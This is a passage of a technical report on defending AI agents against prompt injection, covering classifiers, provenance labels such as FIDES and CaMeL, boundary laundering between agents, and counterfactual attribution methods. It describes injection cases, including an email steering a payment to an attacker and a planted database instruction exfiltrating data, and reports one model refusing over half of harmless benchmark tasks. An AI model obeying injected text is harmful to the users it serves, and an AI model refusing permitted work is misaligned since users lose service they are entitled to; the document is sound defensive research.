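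Anthropic also measured what each part of the prototype contributed, using prompts from people it had paid to attack the system. The attacks succeeded 14% of the time with only the model's safety training, 2% after Anthropic added the input classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The input classifier seems to have stopped most of the attacks that got past the safety training, but the comparison doesn't show how many the output classifier would have stopped by itself.

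In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced separate request and response classifiers with an exchange classifier, because some harmful answers look harmless to a classifier that has not read the request. The new classifier first judges the request alone. Once the model starts to answer, the classifier judges each new batch of tokens together with everything before it. Its training labels apply to the whole exchange.

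The table compares four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the testers' eight forbidden questions.

| System | Compute cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Share of production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
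| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the separate classifiers and refused less traffic, but cost 50% more to run. The vulnerability comparison is based on only 13 successful attacks against the first system and two against the second, and the systems protected different Claude models.

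The last two systems use less compute because a small classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the production system, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses the main model's internal activations. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and for those exchanges the final score is a weighted average of the two stages' scores.

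The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It includes correct refusals, so the rate of false refusals is at most 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% rate from 2025, but their own rebuilt pair of separate classifiers refused only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from something other than reading the request and response together.

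The exchange classifier identifies which side of the exchange caused the trigger only if it triggers before the answer begins. If it triggers forty tokens into the answer, the answer may be harmful, or the request may have brought the score close to the threshold and a fairly harmless answer may have pushed it over.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a user describes two ways of getting into a neighbor's Wi-Fi without permission and asks whether either would work. The model replies, "Yes, the second one."

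Suppose a user describes a break-in method and asks whether it works, and the model confirms that it does in four words that are harmless out of context. A request classifier can flag the question, but it would do so even if the model had refused. A response classifier that receives only those four words has nothing harmful to detect. If it also receives the question as context, it can detect that the answer helps with a break-in. An exchange classifier can detect this too, but it gives a single verdict for the request and response together. Even when a classifier correctly flags the response, the harmful content comes from both the user, who wrote the method, and the model, which confirmed that it works.

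In the second case, the user asks how to get into the neighbor's Wi-Fi and the model declines. A request classifier should flag this exchange and a response classifier should not. WildGuard's three labels cover the whole exchange as a harmful request, a refusal and a harmless response.

Whether an exchange classifier should flag an exchange in which the model refuses a violating question depends on its labeling rule. It should if a positive verdict means that either side contains a violation, but not if it means that the model helped. Anthropic's exchange classifier may block the question before the model can refuse, in which case nobody learns how the model would have responded.

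*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) uses GPT-4o as a judge, with instructions to ignore harmful content in the query and assess only the response. A refusal counts as safe, and a response that "directly responds to the unsafe query" counts as unsafe. The judge still has to read the query to decide whether the response answers it, so the query can influence the verdict despite the instructions.

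Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) measured this influence with *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a set of safety tests for Southeast Asian languages and English. They had Llama Guard 3 judge responses with and without the request. When both the request and the response were harmful, it flagged the request but missed the response in 26% of pairs when judging the response alone, and in 16% when it also saw the request. When only the request was harmful, it flagged the safe response too in 1% of pairs when judging the response alone, and in 4% when it also saw the request. Seeing the request therefore helped it catch more harmful responses, but also led it to flag more safe ones. Most responses in the benchmark are recognizably harmful or harmless by themselves, so the request would probably matter more for an answer like "Yes, the second one."

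### Recovering the side after a joint verdict

A joint verdict on the request and response can catch more violations, but it doesn't identify which side violated the policy. Developers could recover some of that information with separate outputs for each side, token-level scores, or further checks after a trigger.

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard has two classification heads, which are small output layers on one shared model. One head classifies the request when it is complete, and the other classifies each token of the response as it arrives, so a log can record which head triggered. The 8B model's average English scores are 88.3 for requests and 81.1 for responses, two or three points below those of the version that classifies finished text. But the response head works from a representation of the conversation that includes the request, so a harmful request could still affect the verdict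 on a safe response.

To train the response head to score each token, the Qwen team had to find where each unsafe response became unsafe. It cut the response off after each token and had several models continue from there. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, another model judged whether the text up to that token was already unsafe. The first token to pass both tests marked the start of the unsafe part. In nearly 86% of 813 test responses, the first token the finished guard flagged was in the sentence human annotators had chosen.

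Other token-level scores may locate harmful text less precisely. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier was trained to predict whether the whole answer would be harmful, so its score can rise before any harmful text appears. The training method for the 2026 probe reduces the penalty for treating a harmless opening as harmless, which should make the score rise closer to the harmful part. Streaming guards can also do well in tests without locating the harmful text. *NExT-Guard* (2026), for example, counts a response as flagged if the guard triggers at any point in it.

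Even a precise location wouldn't resolve the first hard case, because no word in "Yes, the second one" is harmful. Saving an exchange classifier's score at the end of the request would be more useful, because an analyst could then calculate how much the response added to it.

A deployer can also run separate checks on an exchange after the joint classifier flags it. At Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05%, only about one request in 2,000 would need these checks, so they could be slow and expensive. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the gpt-oss-safeguard models for cases like this, where explainable labels matter more than speed.

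*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) uses one prompt to have a judge model rate the query as safe, dual-use or unsafe, and another to ask six yes-or-no questions about the response, including whether it is safe and whether it is a refusal. An analyst could use both prompts, add a check on the response without the request, and compare the results.

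| Request alone | Response alone | Response with request | Refusal? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged | Either | The request was harmful and the response was not |
| Not flagged | Flagged | Flagged | No | The model introduced the violation |
| Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | No | Both sides violated the policy |
| Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged | No | The response is harmful as an answer to this request |
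| Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged | Yes | The request probably biased the verdict on a safe refusal |
| Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged | No | The violation is in the combination |

In the fourth and fifth rows, "Yes, the second one" and a misjudged refusal can produce the same three verdicts, and only the refusal label distinguishes them. The trigger in the last row can't be attributed to the request or the response alone.

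The second pass depends on accurate checks, and Tasawong and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 was often wrong. When the request and response were both harmful, the guard's separate verdicts were both correct in only 55% of pairs. When a safe request got a harmful response, at least one verdict was wrong in more than 99% of pairs, and the guard often called both safe. An analyst would need to identify this combination of safe request and harmful response to conclude that the model introduced the problem. The 99% figure may exaggerate the weakness, because Tasawong and colleagues counted culturally sensitive requests as safe but sensitive responses as harmful, which could have put many borderline pairs into this group.

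These methods separate the model's input from its output, but they don't by themselves separate the user's message from a fetched email. They would also have trouble with the payment to Mallory, a version of the first hard case. A call that pays a named person contains nothing harmful by itself, so a classifier could recognize the problem only by comparing the call with the user's request to pay Alice.

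## Who wrote the flagged text: tracking provenance through an agent

The position of a flagged passage often doesn't show its origin, meaning who first wrote it, because users and agents move text around. Users paste in other people's emails, and a model may quote, translate or summarize a document. The model's version then appears as its output, becomes part of its input on the next turn, and may reach another agent as a message.

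Text can also resurface in a later session. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential financial forecast and saves it to memory. Three days later, in a new session, the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the saved note and includes the revenue figure. If a guardrail flagged that figure, the second session's log would show only that it came from the agent's memory.

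An analyst can look for the origin of flagged text afterwards by comparing texts, or the system can track it while the agent runs. Tracking relies on provenance labels, which are metadata about where a piece of text came from.

### How labels spread through a conversation

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Microsoft researchers Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), describes the basic method in detail. The method is adapted from older work on computer security and, in its simplest form, has two labels, trusted and untrusted, and three steps.

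1. The system labels each input as it arrives. By default, the system prompt and the user's message are trusted. A tool's result gets a label that depends on where the tool read it, so a company database might be trusted and the public web untrusted.
2. Derived text gets the least trusted label among its inputs. The system treats everything the model generates as derived from the whole conversation, because it cannot tell which parts the model used.
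3. Before a consequential tool call, a policy checks the labels on the call and on its arguments. It allows the call only if all of them are trusted.

Costa and colleagues write the operation that combines labels as ⊔. Trusted ⊔ trusted is trusted, and anything combined with untrusted is untrusted. A call to a tool with label ℓ₀ and arguments with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ may run only if ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = trusted.

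A more informative label can list everyone who could have written a piece of data. When the system combines two pieces, the new label includes everyone on either list. A confidentiality label can instead list everyone allowed to read the data, and combining two pieces keeps only the people on both lists. If Ann and Bob may read one document and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a text based on both.

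The list of possible writers is the closest of these to a record of origin. In the payment to Mallory, a user asks an assistant to read the day's mail and pay Alice's invoice. Leaving out the deployer's system prompt, the labels would develop as follows.

| Step | Event | Trust label | Possible writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user makes the request | Trusted | User |
| 2 | The model calls the mail tool | Trusted | User |
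| 3 | The tool returns Alice's invoice and the stranger's email | Untrusted | Alice, stranger |
| 4 | The model generates a payment call | Untrusted | User, Alice, stranger |

The policy allows the call in step 2 and blocks the one in step 4. It would block step 4 whether the money was going to Mallory or to Alice, because both calls would have the same labels. The list in step 4 rules out anyone whose text never reached the conversation, but it does not show which of the three people supplied the account number. The model is not on the list, so if it had made up the payee, the label would still name the user, Alice and the stranger, even though none of them wrote the name.

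Pasted text causes a different error. If the user copies the stranger's email into the chat, the default rule labels it as trusted text from the user. The label is wrong from the start, and all text derived from the email inherits it.

### One email marks everything

The stranger's email stays in the conversation after step 3, so everything the model generates from then on is untrusted. If the user next types a complete instruction to pay a plumber, with the amount and account number, the policy will block that payment too, although nothing in it came from an email.

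The main objection to provenance labels is that they spread so far that the agent can no longer do its job. Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo to measure this effect on agents running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The benchmark has 97 ordinary user tasks in four simulated settings and a set of attacks hidden in the data that tools return. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

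| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Label checks cut the ordinary agent's success by more than half in three of the four settings. Travel was the exception because many of its tasks use tools that the policy allows even in an untrusted conversation.

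### FIDES

Costa and colleagues proposed FIDES, in the last row, to limit the spread. When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the conversation keeps its trusted label. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. FIDES can do this field by field, so the model might see an email's date but not its body.

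The agent often needs information from untrusted text stored in a variable. FIDES then lets it query a quarantined model, a separate model that has no tools. Simon Willison proposed this separation in 2023 as the "Dual LLM" pattern. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text, and its answer goes into another variable, which inherits the untrusted label. An injected instruction may corrupt the answer but cannot make the quarantined model send an email or a payment.

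Sometimes the main model has to see the quarantined model's answer because its next step depends on it. For example, the task might be to create a calendar event only if an email requests a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and record the restriction in the label. A policy may then accept an untrusted yes or no, which is very unlikely to contain an injected instruction, while still rejecting untrusted free text.

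In the mailbox case, the main model would never read the emails. It would ask the quarantined model for Alice's account number, then call the payment tool with "Alice" as the payee and the variable as the account. The payee would be labeled trusted, because the name came from the user's request, and the account number would be labeled untrusted. An analyst would know which part of the call came from the user and which came from the mail, which the single label in step 4 could not show.

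But the quarantined model still reads the stranger's email and might return Mallory's account number as Alice's. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can manipulate these answers. A policy that requires a trusted account number would block both the fraudulent payment and the honest one. If the system could confirm that an email came from Alice, asking the quarantined model about that email alone would be safer and would also rule out the stranger as a possible writer. Mail servers can authenticate sender addresses, so an address may deserve more trust than the text below it.

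With label checks on, FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark, after Costa and colleagues corrected cases that the benchmark had misjudged. The ordinary agent with label checks also stopped every attack. Without the checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, whose model could then open the variables and follow the instructions inside. The checks therefore provide the guarantee, and the variables recover some of the usefulness lost to the checks. FIDES completed about eight percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with checks, and about 16 more when both used o1, a stronger reasoning model.

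Some of the remaining failures were intentional, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. Others occurred because GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names. The labels were also easier to assign than they would be in a real product. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a deployer does not know in advance where attackers will put their text.

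### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL also uses a quarantined model, but its main model writes the entire plan before any tool runs. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the main model, which is privileged, receives the user's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and sends untrusted text to the quarantined model when the program requires it.

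The program for the invoice might have three lines: fetch today's emails, ask the quarantined model for Alice's account number, and pay that account. The stranger's email cannot add a fourth line, because the model that wrote the program never reads that email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which existing branch of the program runs, but it cannot create a new one.

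The email can still change the account number, so CaMeL also attaches "capabilities" to every value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes these as the set of sources that have affected the value and the set of components allowed to read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their capabilities, and returns a decision with a reason. The interpreter works out the sources from the program, so it does not have to assume that every value depends on everything in the conversation. If the user had also asked for a payment to the plumber and typed the account number, that number would not be marked as affected by the stranger's email, even though the same program had fetched it.

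The drawback is that the privileged model has to plan without seeing any data. It even has to write code for handling a tool's output before seeing that output, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool. Several later papers compared CaMeL with other defenses on AgentDojo. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *Kairos* (2026) reports that 0.4% of attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 40.4% of ordinary tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, *AgentSys* (2026) found no successful attacks and a completion rate of about 30%, less than half that of an undefended agent.

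CaMeL did even worse on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that change as the agent works. It completed none of them with any of four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A fixed plan probably helps little when the agent has to respond to what it finds.

These figures may understate how well CaMeL would perform now. Three of the four papers promote a rival system, and the models they name are old. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, tested it on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

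The two designs also differ in token use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for CaMeL and 29.6 times for FIDES, which sends the whole history back to its main model at every step.

### Labels that get lost between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way for text to lose its label. They built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One searched a database of job applicants, one sent notifications, and an orchestrator assigned the work. The user asked the team to send a summary of the applicants to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

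The first two agents to handle the data, the database agent and the orchestrator, kept it in variables and followed their plans. The orchestrator then inserted the summary into its written instructions for the notification agent, which treated those instructions as coming from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted sentence and added an email to its plan. Every agent had followed its own rules, but the attacker's text had become a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. It resembles the pasted email case, with the orchestrator in the user's place.

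Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Such data must be passed in the variables, which keep their labels and stay hidden from the next agent's privileged model.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average. Protecting each agent separately cut this to 0.2%, or about nine attacks in total, all of which used boundary laundering. With multi-CaMeL, none succeeded. The gain over separate protection is small on this benchmark, but it matters for establishing origin because those harmful instructions would have appeared in the log as one agent's request to another.

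An agent's memory also needs provenance tracking. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) argues that labels on sensitive data must persist across sessions. NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues' auditing system, saves the labels with the stored text and restores them when the agent retrieves that text. In the financial forecast example, this would connect the figure in the report to the original document.

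Other successors check the plan before it runs. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, models every path CaMeL's program could take and checks those paths against rules. One rule is that no money transfer may have an untrusted recipient or amount. A plan that broke this rule would fail before the agent fetched any mail, and the privileged model would receive an example of the violation and try to repair the plan. CaMeLoT also gives the quarantined model's output a separate label, the least trusted of four, so its records show whether text came straight from a tool or was extracted by a model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) moves the checks into a programming language's compiler, which tracks what the agent's code is allowed to do instead of tracking each piece of data at run time.

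### Narrower labels

Variables and quarantined models stop labels from spreading too far by keeping untrusted text away from the main model. Another approach is to let the model read everything but pass on fewer labels. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds the messages that influenced a response and generates the response again from those messages alone. The new response is about as useful as the old one and carries only the labels of those messages. If the user typed the plumber's details, the method would probably leave out the stranger's email, and the payment could go ahead.

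A deployer could also run a document through a prompt-injection detector and upgrade its label if the detector finds nothing. But the detector will sometimes be wrong, which brings back the uncertainty that labels were meant to remove. Costa and colleagues consider such upgrades promising but warn that they can weaken the guarantees.

*Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) makes a more basic criticism of labels, which show where a value came from but not whether it is correct. A system that relies on them therefore has to refuse every important value from an untrusted source, and Ahad and colleagues found that ordinary tasks often need such values. The paper proposes accepting a value when enough independently controlled sources agree on it. Ten emails from the same stranger would count as one source, but Alice's account number might qualify if it appeared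 both in her email and in the records of an earlier payment.

### Whether the model knows who is speaking

All these systems keep their labels outside the model. It would be simpler if the model itself tracked who wrote what, and developers have tried several ways to do this. The most basic is to put role markers around each message. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to follow an "instruction hierarchy", a ranking of roles like OpenAI's chain of command.

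In the same year, Hines and colleagues proposed spotlighting, which Microsoft's Foundry now offers. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text throughout, not only at the start and end of a message. Both methods depend on what a model has learned to do, so neither is guaranteed to work. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL was considerably more secure than spotlighting on AgentDojo.

Ye and colleagues, who found that models rely more on style than on role markers, measured this inside the models. They put passages of ordinary web text inside each role's markers in turn, so that only the markers differed, and trained a probe to identify the role from the model's activations. In a conversation about gardening, the probe gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the entire conversation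 inside the user's markers. The models seem to represent style and markers as the same thing.

Injected text was more likely to make an agent leak data when the model's activations resembled those for user text. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% where the resemblance was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

Ye and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why a model might resist an injection. It might represent the text as tool output and therefore not as a command, or it might have learned to recognize a familiar attack. Only in the first case would the model know where the text came from, which makes the good results of recent models harder to interpret. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. But Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks when there was no attack, possibly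 because it associated the benchmark with prompt injection. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks.

The effect also appears in models that Ye and colleagues did not study. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security company Operant AI, adapted the role probe to two newer open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They measured how well the probe separated injected prompts from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma for injections that the model obeyed, and 0.63 and 0.76 for those that failed. This fits the idea that an attack works better when the model treats the attacker's text as coming from a privileged role. A method that tracks how far the model's attention has shifted away from the original instruction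 did better on successful attacks, scoring 0.95 and 0.89.

Models do not always resist an attack they recognize. Gupta and Tembey cite Dong and colleagues, who studied 634 turns in which an internal probe had correctly detected an injection. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognized the risk but took no defensive action.

These findings mean that a model's attribution of a passage is weak evidence of who wrote it. A probe can show which role the model's activations resemble, but text that a stranger writes in a user's style will produce much the same reading as text from a user.

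### Verbatim copies, translations and summaries

Many agents keep no provenance labels, and those that do may end up with a label that lists every source. In either case, an analyst has to compare the flagged text with everything the agent read. NeuroTaint automates this comparison after the agent has finished. Cai and colleagues tested it on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios. In half of them, text from an untrusted source affects a sensitive tool call.

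**Verbatim copies** are the easiest to trace. NeuroTaint adds a unique random string to each tool result, and if the string appears in a later tool call, the model must have copied it. If the model copies only an account number, the string won't appear there, so NeuroTaint also looks for shorter overlaps. These two checks found all 60 scenarios that depended on them.

A match shows that the agent had read the words, but not who wrote them first. If a colleague forwarded the stranger's email, the match would lead to the colleague's message, and the analyst would have to read the quoted part to trace the words to the stranger. An attacker can also quote a genuine invoice, so two emails might contain the same account number.

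The words of a translation can come from the model while the content comes from someone else. Suppose the stranger's email is in Portuguese and the agent puts an English version of it in a message to the user, where a guardrail flags a threat. If the email contained that threat, it came from the stranger, even though the model chose every English word. If the Portuguese was mild and the model translated it as a threat, the threat came from the model. An analyst therefore has to establish that the English text came from the email and then compare the flagged meaning with the original.

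Matching words will not find most translations. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records a separate origin for each argument of a tool call and can recognize protected data after certain standard re-encodings. The paper acknowledges that this check misses paraphrases, translations and text split into fragments. NeuroTaint instead converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how similar the lists are. Translation usually leaves account numbers and email addresses unchanged, so an analyst can search for those first. If a quarantined model made the translation, FIDES and CaMeL would not need to compare texts, because the output would inherit the Portuguese email's label.

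**Summaries** are even harder to trace, because they mix several authors' content with the model's own choices. An injected sentence may also be such a small part of a long page that the page as a whole barely resembles the summary. NeuroTaint therefore splits the source into chunks and compares each one with the summary. It detected 75 of the 85 scenarios in which the evidence was mainly similarity of meaning. Most of its misses involved repeated paraphrasing or text that had passed through memory. It also raised 16 false alarms in the 200 scenarios where nothing had spread, mostly because the output was on the same topic as the source or contained something the model could have known already.

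Labels produce a different kind of error. A summary of ten emails inherits all ten senders as possible writers, even of an accusation that none of the emails makes. A comparison that finds no matching sentence would suggest that the model made the accusation up. Cai and colleagues ran FIDES on TaintBench as a detector, treating any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as evidence that text had spread. It raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 of the 200 real cases. This is a poor test of FIDES's security, because FIDES was designed to block risky calls rather than find authors, but it does show that a path alone proves little about origin.

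A summary can also be wrong because of what it leaves out. Costa and colleagues mention an email that instructs the model to return an empty summary. The label on that summary would list the email's sender, along with everyone else whose mail the model had read. A comparison would find nothing, because the summary contains no text. An analyst would have to rerun the model without the email to identify it as the cause.

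## What caused the model's action: tests that remove or weaken a source

Running the model again without a suspicious email is a counterfactual test. If the model no longer proposes the payment, the email was a cause. The test works even when the email and the action share no words.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which looks for the sources that led a model to make a statement, from corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support it. If a model misreads Alice's invoice for $100 and proposes to pay her $1,000, the invoice caused the $1,000 figure even though no source supports it.

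Several guardrails run counterfactual tests while an agent is working. They differ mainly in which text they change before running the model again.

### Leave-one-out scores

A single rerun gives a rough answer, because a source can make an action more likely without being necessary for it. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can measure how much the source changes the probability of the action. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of an action is the product of its tokens' probabilities. These products are tiny, so researchers work with their logarithms.

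The leave-one-out score of a piece of context X for an action Y is the drop in the action's log-probability when X is missing from the full context C:

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, divide this score by the number of tokens in the action, because small differences add up over a long tool call. They then compare each piece of external text, S, with the user's request, U. Their rule flags S when

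Δ(S) / length > Δ(U) / length − τ

where τ is a margin that the deployer chooses.

Suppose the payment tool in the mailbox example needs only a name and an amount, and the model's call to pay Mallory is 20 tokens long. The log-probabilities below are invented.

| Context | Log-probability of the call | Drop | Drop per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −4 | | |
| Without the user's request | −6 | 2 | 0.10 |
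| Without the stranger's email | −16 | 12 | 0.60 |

With natural logarithms, the call becomes about 7 times less likely without the user's request and about 160,000 times less likely without the email. At τ = 0 the rule flags the email, because 0.60 is more than 0.10. If Alice's invoice scored 0.02 for the same call, the rule would not flag it at τ = 0 but would at τ = 0.1, which lowers the threshold to zero. With a high enough τ, the rule flags every piece of external text.

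Dividing by length makes no difference at τ = 0, since both scores are for the same call. At other values of τ, it allows the same margin to be used for short and long calls.

These scores are not shares of the blame, and they need not add up to any particular total. A score can also be negative. A system prompt that warns against unknown payees would probably have a negative score here, because the payment to Mallory would be more likely without it.

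### CausalArmor

Kim and colleagues, most of them at Google, released CausalArmor in February 2026. It calculates scores only when the agent proposes a privileged action, meaning a tool call with serious or irreversible effects, such as sending a message or making a payment. A single batch contains the full context, the context without the user's request, and, for each piece of external text, the context without that piece.

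Commercial models often do not provide the probabilities needed for this calculation, and running a large model on every version would be slow. CausalArmor therefore uses a smaller open model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, as a proxy. The proxy only calculates its own probability of generating the call that the agent's model proposed.

When the rule flags a piece of text, CausalArmor has another model rewrite it, removing instructions and keeping facts relevant to the user's request. CausalArmor then replaces all the agent's reasoning since that text with a placeholder and lets the agent choose its action again. In one banking test without this replacement, the agent had already reasoned that it needed to make a payment to open a file. Cleaning the file left that reasoning in place, and the agent made the payment. Across all the models and attacks that Kim and colleagues tested, replacing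 the reasoning cut the share of successful attacks from 1.75% to 0.29%.

The most demanding test used DoomArena, a benchmark in which a second model reads the agent's conversation with a customer and plants text in a shop's product catalog. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, CausalArmor cut the attack success rate from 88.87% to 3.65%. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 73.57% to 70.96%, and these tasks took 38% longer. PiGuard, a classifier trained to detect injected text, allowed 5.57% of attacks to succeed but reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 55.13%.

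On AgentDojo, CausalArmor kept attack success below 1% for all three models. Completion of harmless tasks rose slightly with Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 89.4% to 82.5% with Claude 4 Sonnet and from 92.8% to 86.6% with Gemini 3 Pro.

Kim and colleagues also prove a bound on the risk. Suppose that, after any cleaning, the authorized action's log-probability always exceeds that of each malicious action by at least m. The probability of any malicious action over T steps, with M possible malicious actions, is then at most T × M × e^(−m). With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and a margin of 10, the bound is about 0.23%. The proof assumes this margin, so the bound fails if the rule misses the harmful text or the cleaning leaves it effective.

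### An honest account number

A source can get a high leave-one-out score because it contains an instruction or because it contains a fact the task needs. Most payment calls include an account number. If Alice's ten-digit number appears only in her invoice, a model without the invoice has to guess it, which lowers the log-probability of the correct call by about 23, the natural logarithm of ten billion. Averaged over a 20-token call, that drop alone would give the invoice a score of about 1.15. The rule would flag the invoice unless the user's request scored at least as high, even though the user asked for exactly this payment.

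Kim and colleagues found that the user's request usually had more influence than external text in AgentDojo's harmless runs, which implies that this problem doesn't arise in many tasks. When it does, CausalArmor's response limits the damage, because a rewritten invoice should still contain the account number and the agent can propose the same payment again. But an analyst who treated every flag as evidence of an attack would still accuse Alice.

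The size of each piece also affects which sources the test can tell apart. CausalArmor's implementation treats each tool result as one piece, so if the mail tool returned the whole day's mail, Alice's invoice and the stranger's email would share a score. To score them separately, the deployer would first have to split the result into individual emails.

### AttriGuard

Removing an email takes away its facts along with its instructions. In *AttriGuard* (March 2026), He, Zhu and colleagues weaken the instructions and try to keep the facts. Their guardrail tests every tool call before it runs.

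1. An auxiliary model rewrites the external text. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences and direct instructions into third-person reports, so a line telling assistants to pay Mallory might become "The text states that a payment to Mallory should be made." A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary.
2. The agent's own model runs again on a copy of the conversation. The user's request and the agent's earlier actions stay the same, but the rewritten text replaces the original.
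3. AttriGuard checks whether the proposed call survives. It survives if the second run contains a call to the same tool with the same arguments, and fails if the second run never calls that tool. If only the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the call still fits the user's task.

If a call fails, the agent receives an empty result and a warning, and continues with the user's task. In the mailbox example, the agent should still be able to make a legitimate payment, because the user asked for it and the rewritten invoice still contains Alice's account number. If the agent proposed to pay Mallory in the original run and Alice in the second, it would have called the payment tool both times, so the judge would have to notice that the payee had changed.

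He and colleagues express the ideal version of this test as the difference between the call's log-probability with the original text and its log-probability if that text could inform the agent but not steer it. This is much like a leave-one-out score. AttriGuard's survival test substitutes for this calculation and needs only the model's output, so it works with commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable.

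The second run reuses the agent's earlier actions because two independent runs would gradually diverge even without an attack. The second run is only a check, and the real agent keeps working from the original text. When He and colleagues made GPT-4.1-mini work from the rewritten text alone, it completed 61.8% of harmless tasks, compared with 70.6% when the rewritten text was used only for the check.

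In tests with four models and two benchmarks, AttriGuard stopped every static attack (fixed text that the attacker does not adjust to the defense). CaMeL, which plans the whole task before reading any external text, also stopped them all, but it completed fewer tasks and took longer. The table gives AgentDojo results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. He and colleagues measured time and token use during attacks, and the token counts cover only the agent's own model.

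| Defense | Harmless tasks completed, Gemini / Llama | Seconds per task, Gemini / Llama | Input tokens per task, Gemini / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% / 59.8% | 11 / 14 | 11,924 / 22,770 |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% / 54.4% | 32 / 41 | 12,804 / 45,419 |
| CaMeL | 38.0% / 37.0% | 165 / 105 | 126,572 / 89,720 |

AttriGuard's second run would normally roughly double the token count, as it did for Llama. For Gemini, the totals with and without AttriGuard were nearly equal because the undefended agent used so many tokens carrying out attackers' tasks.

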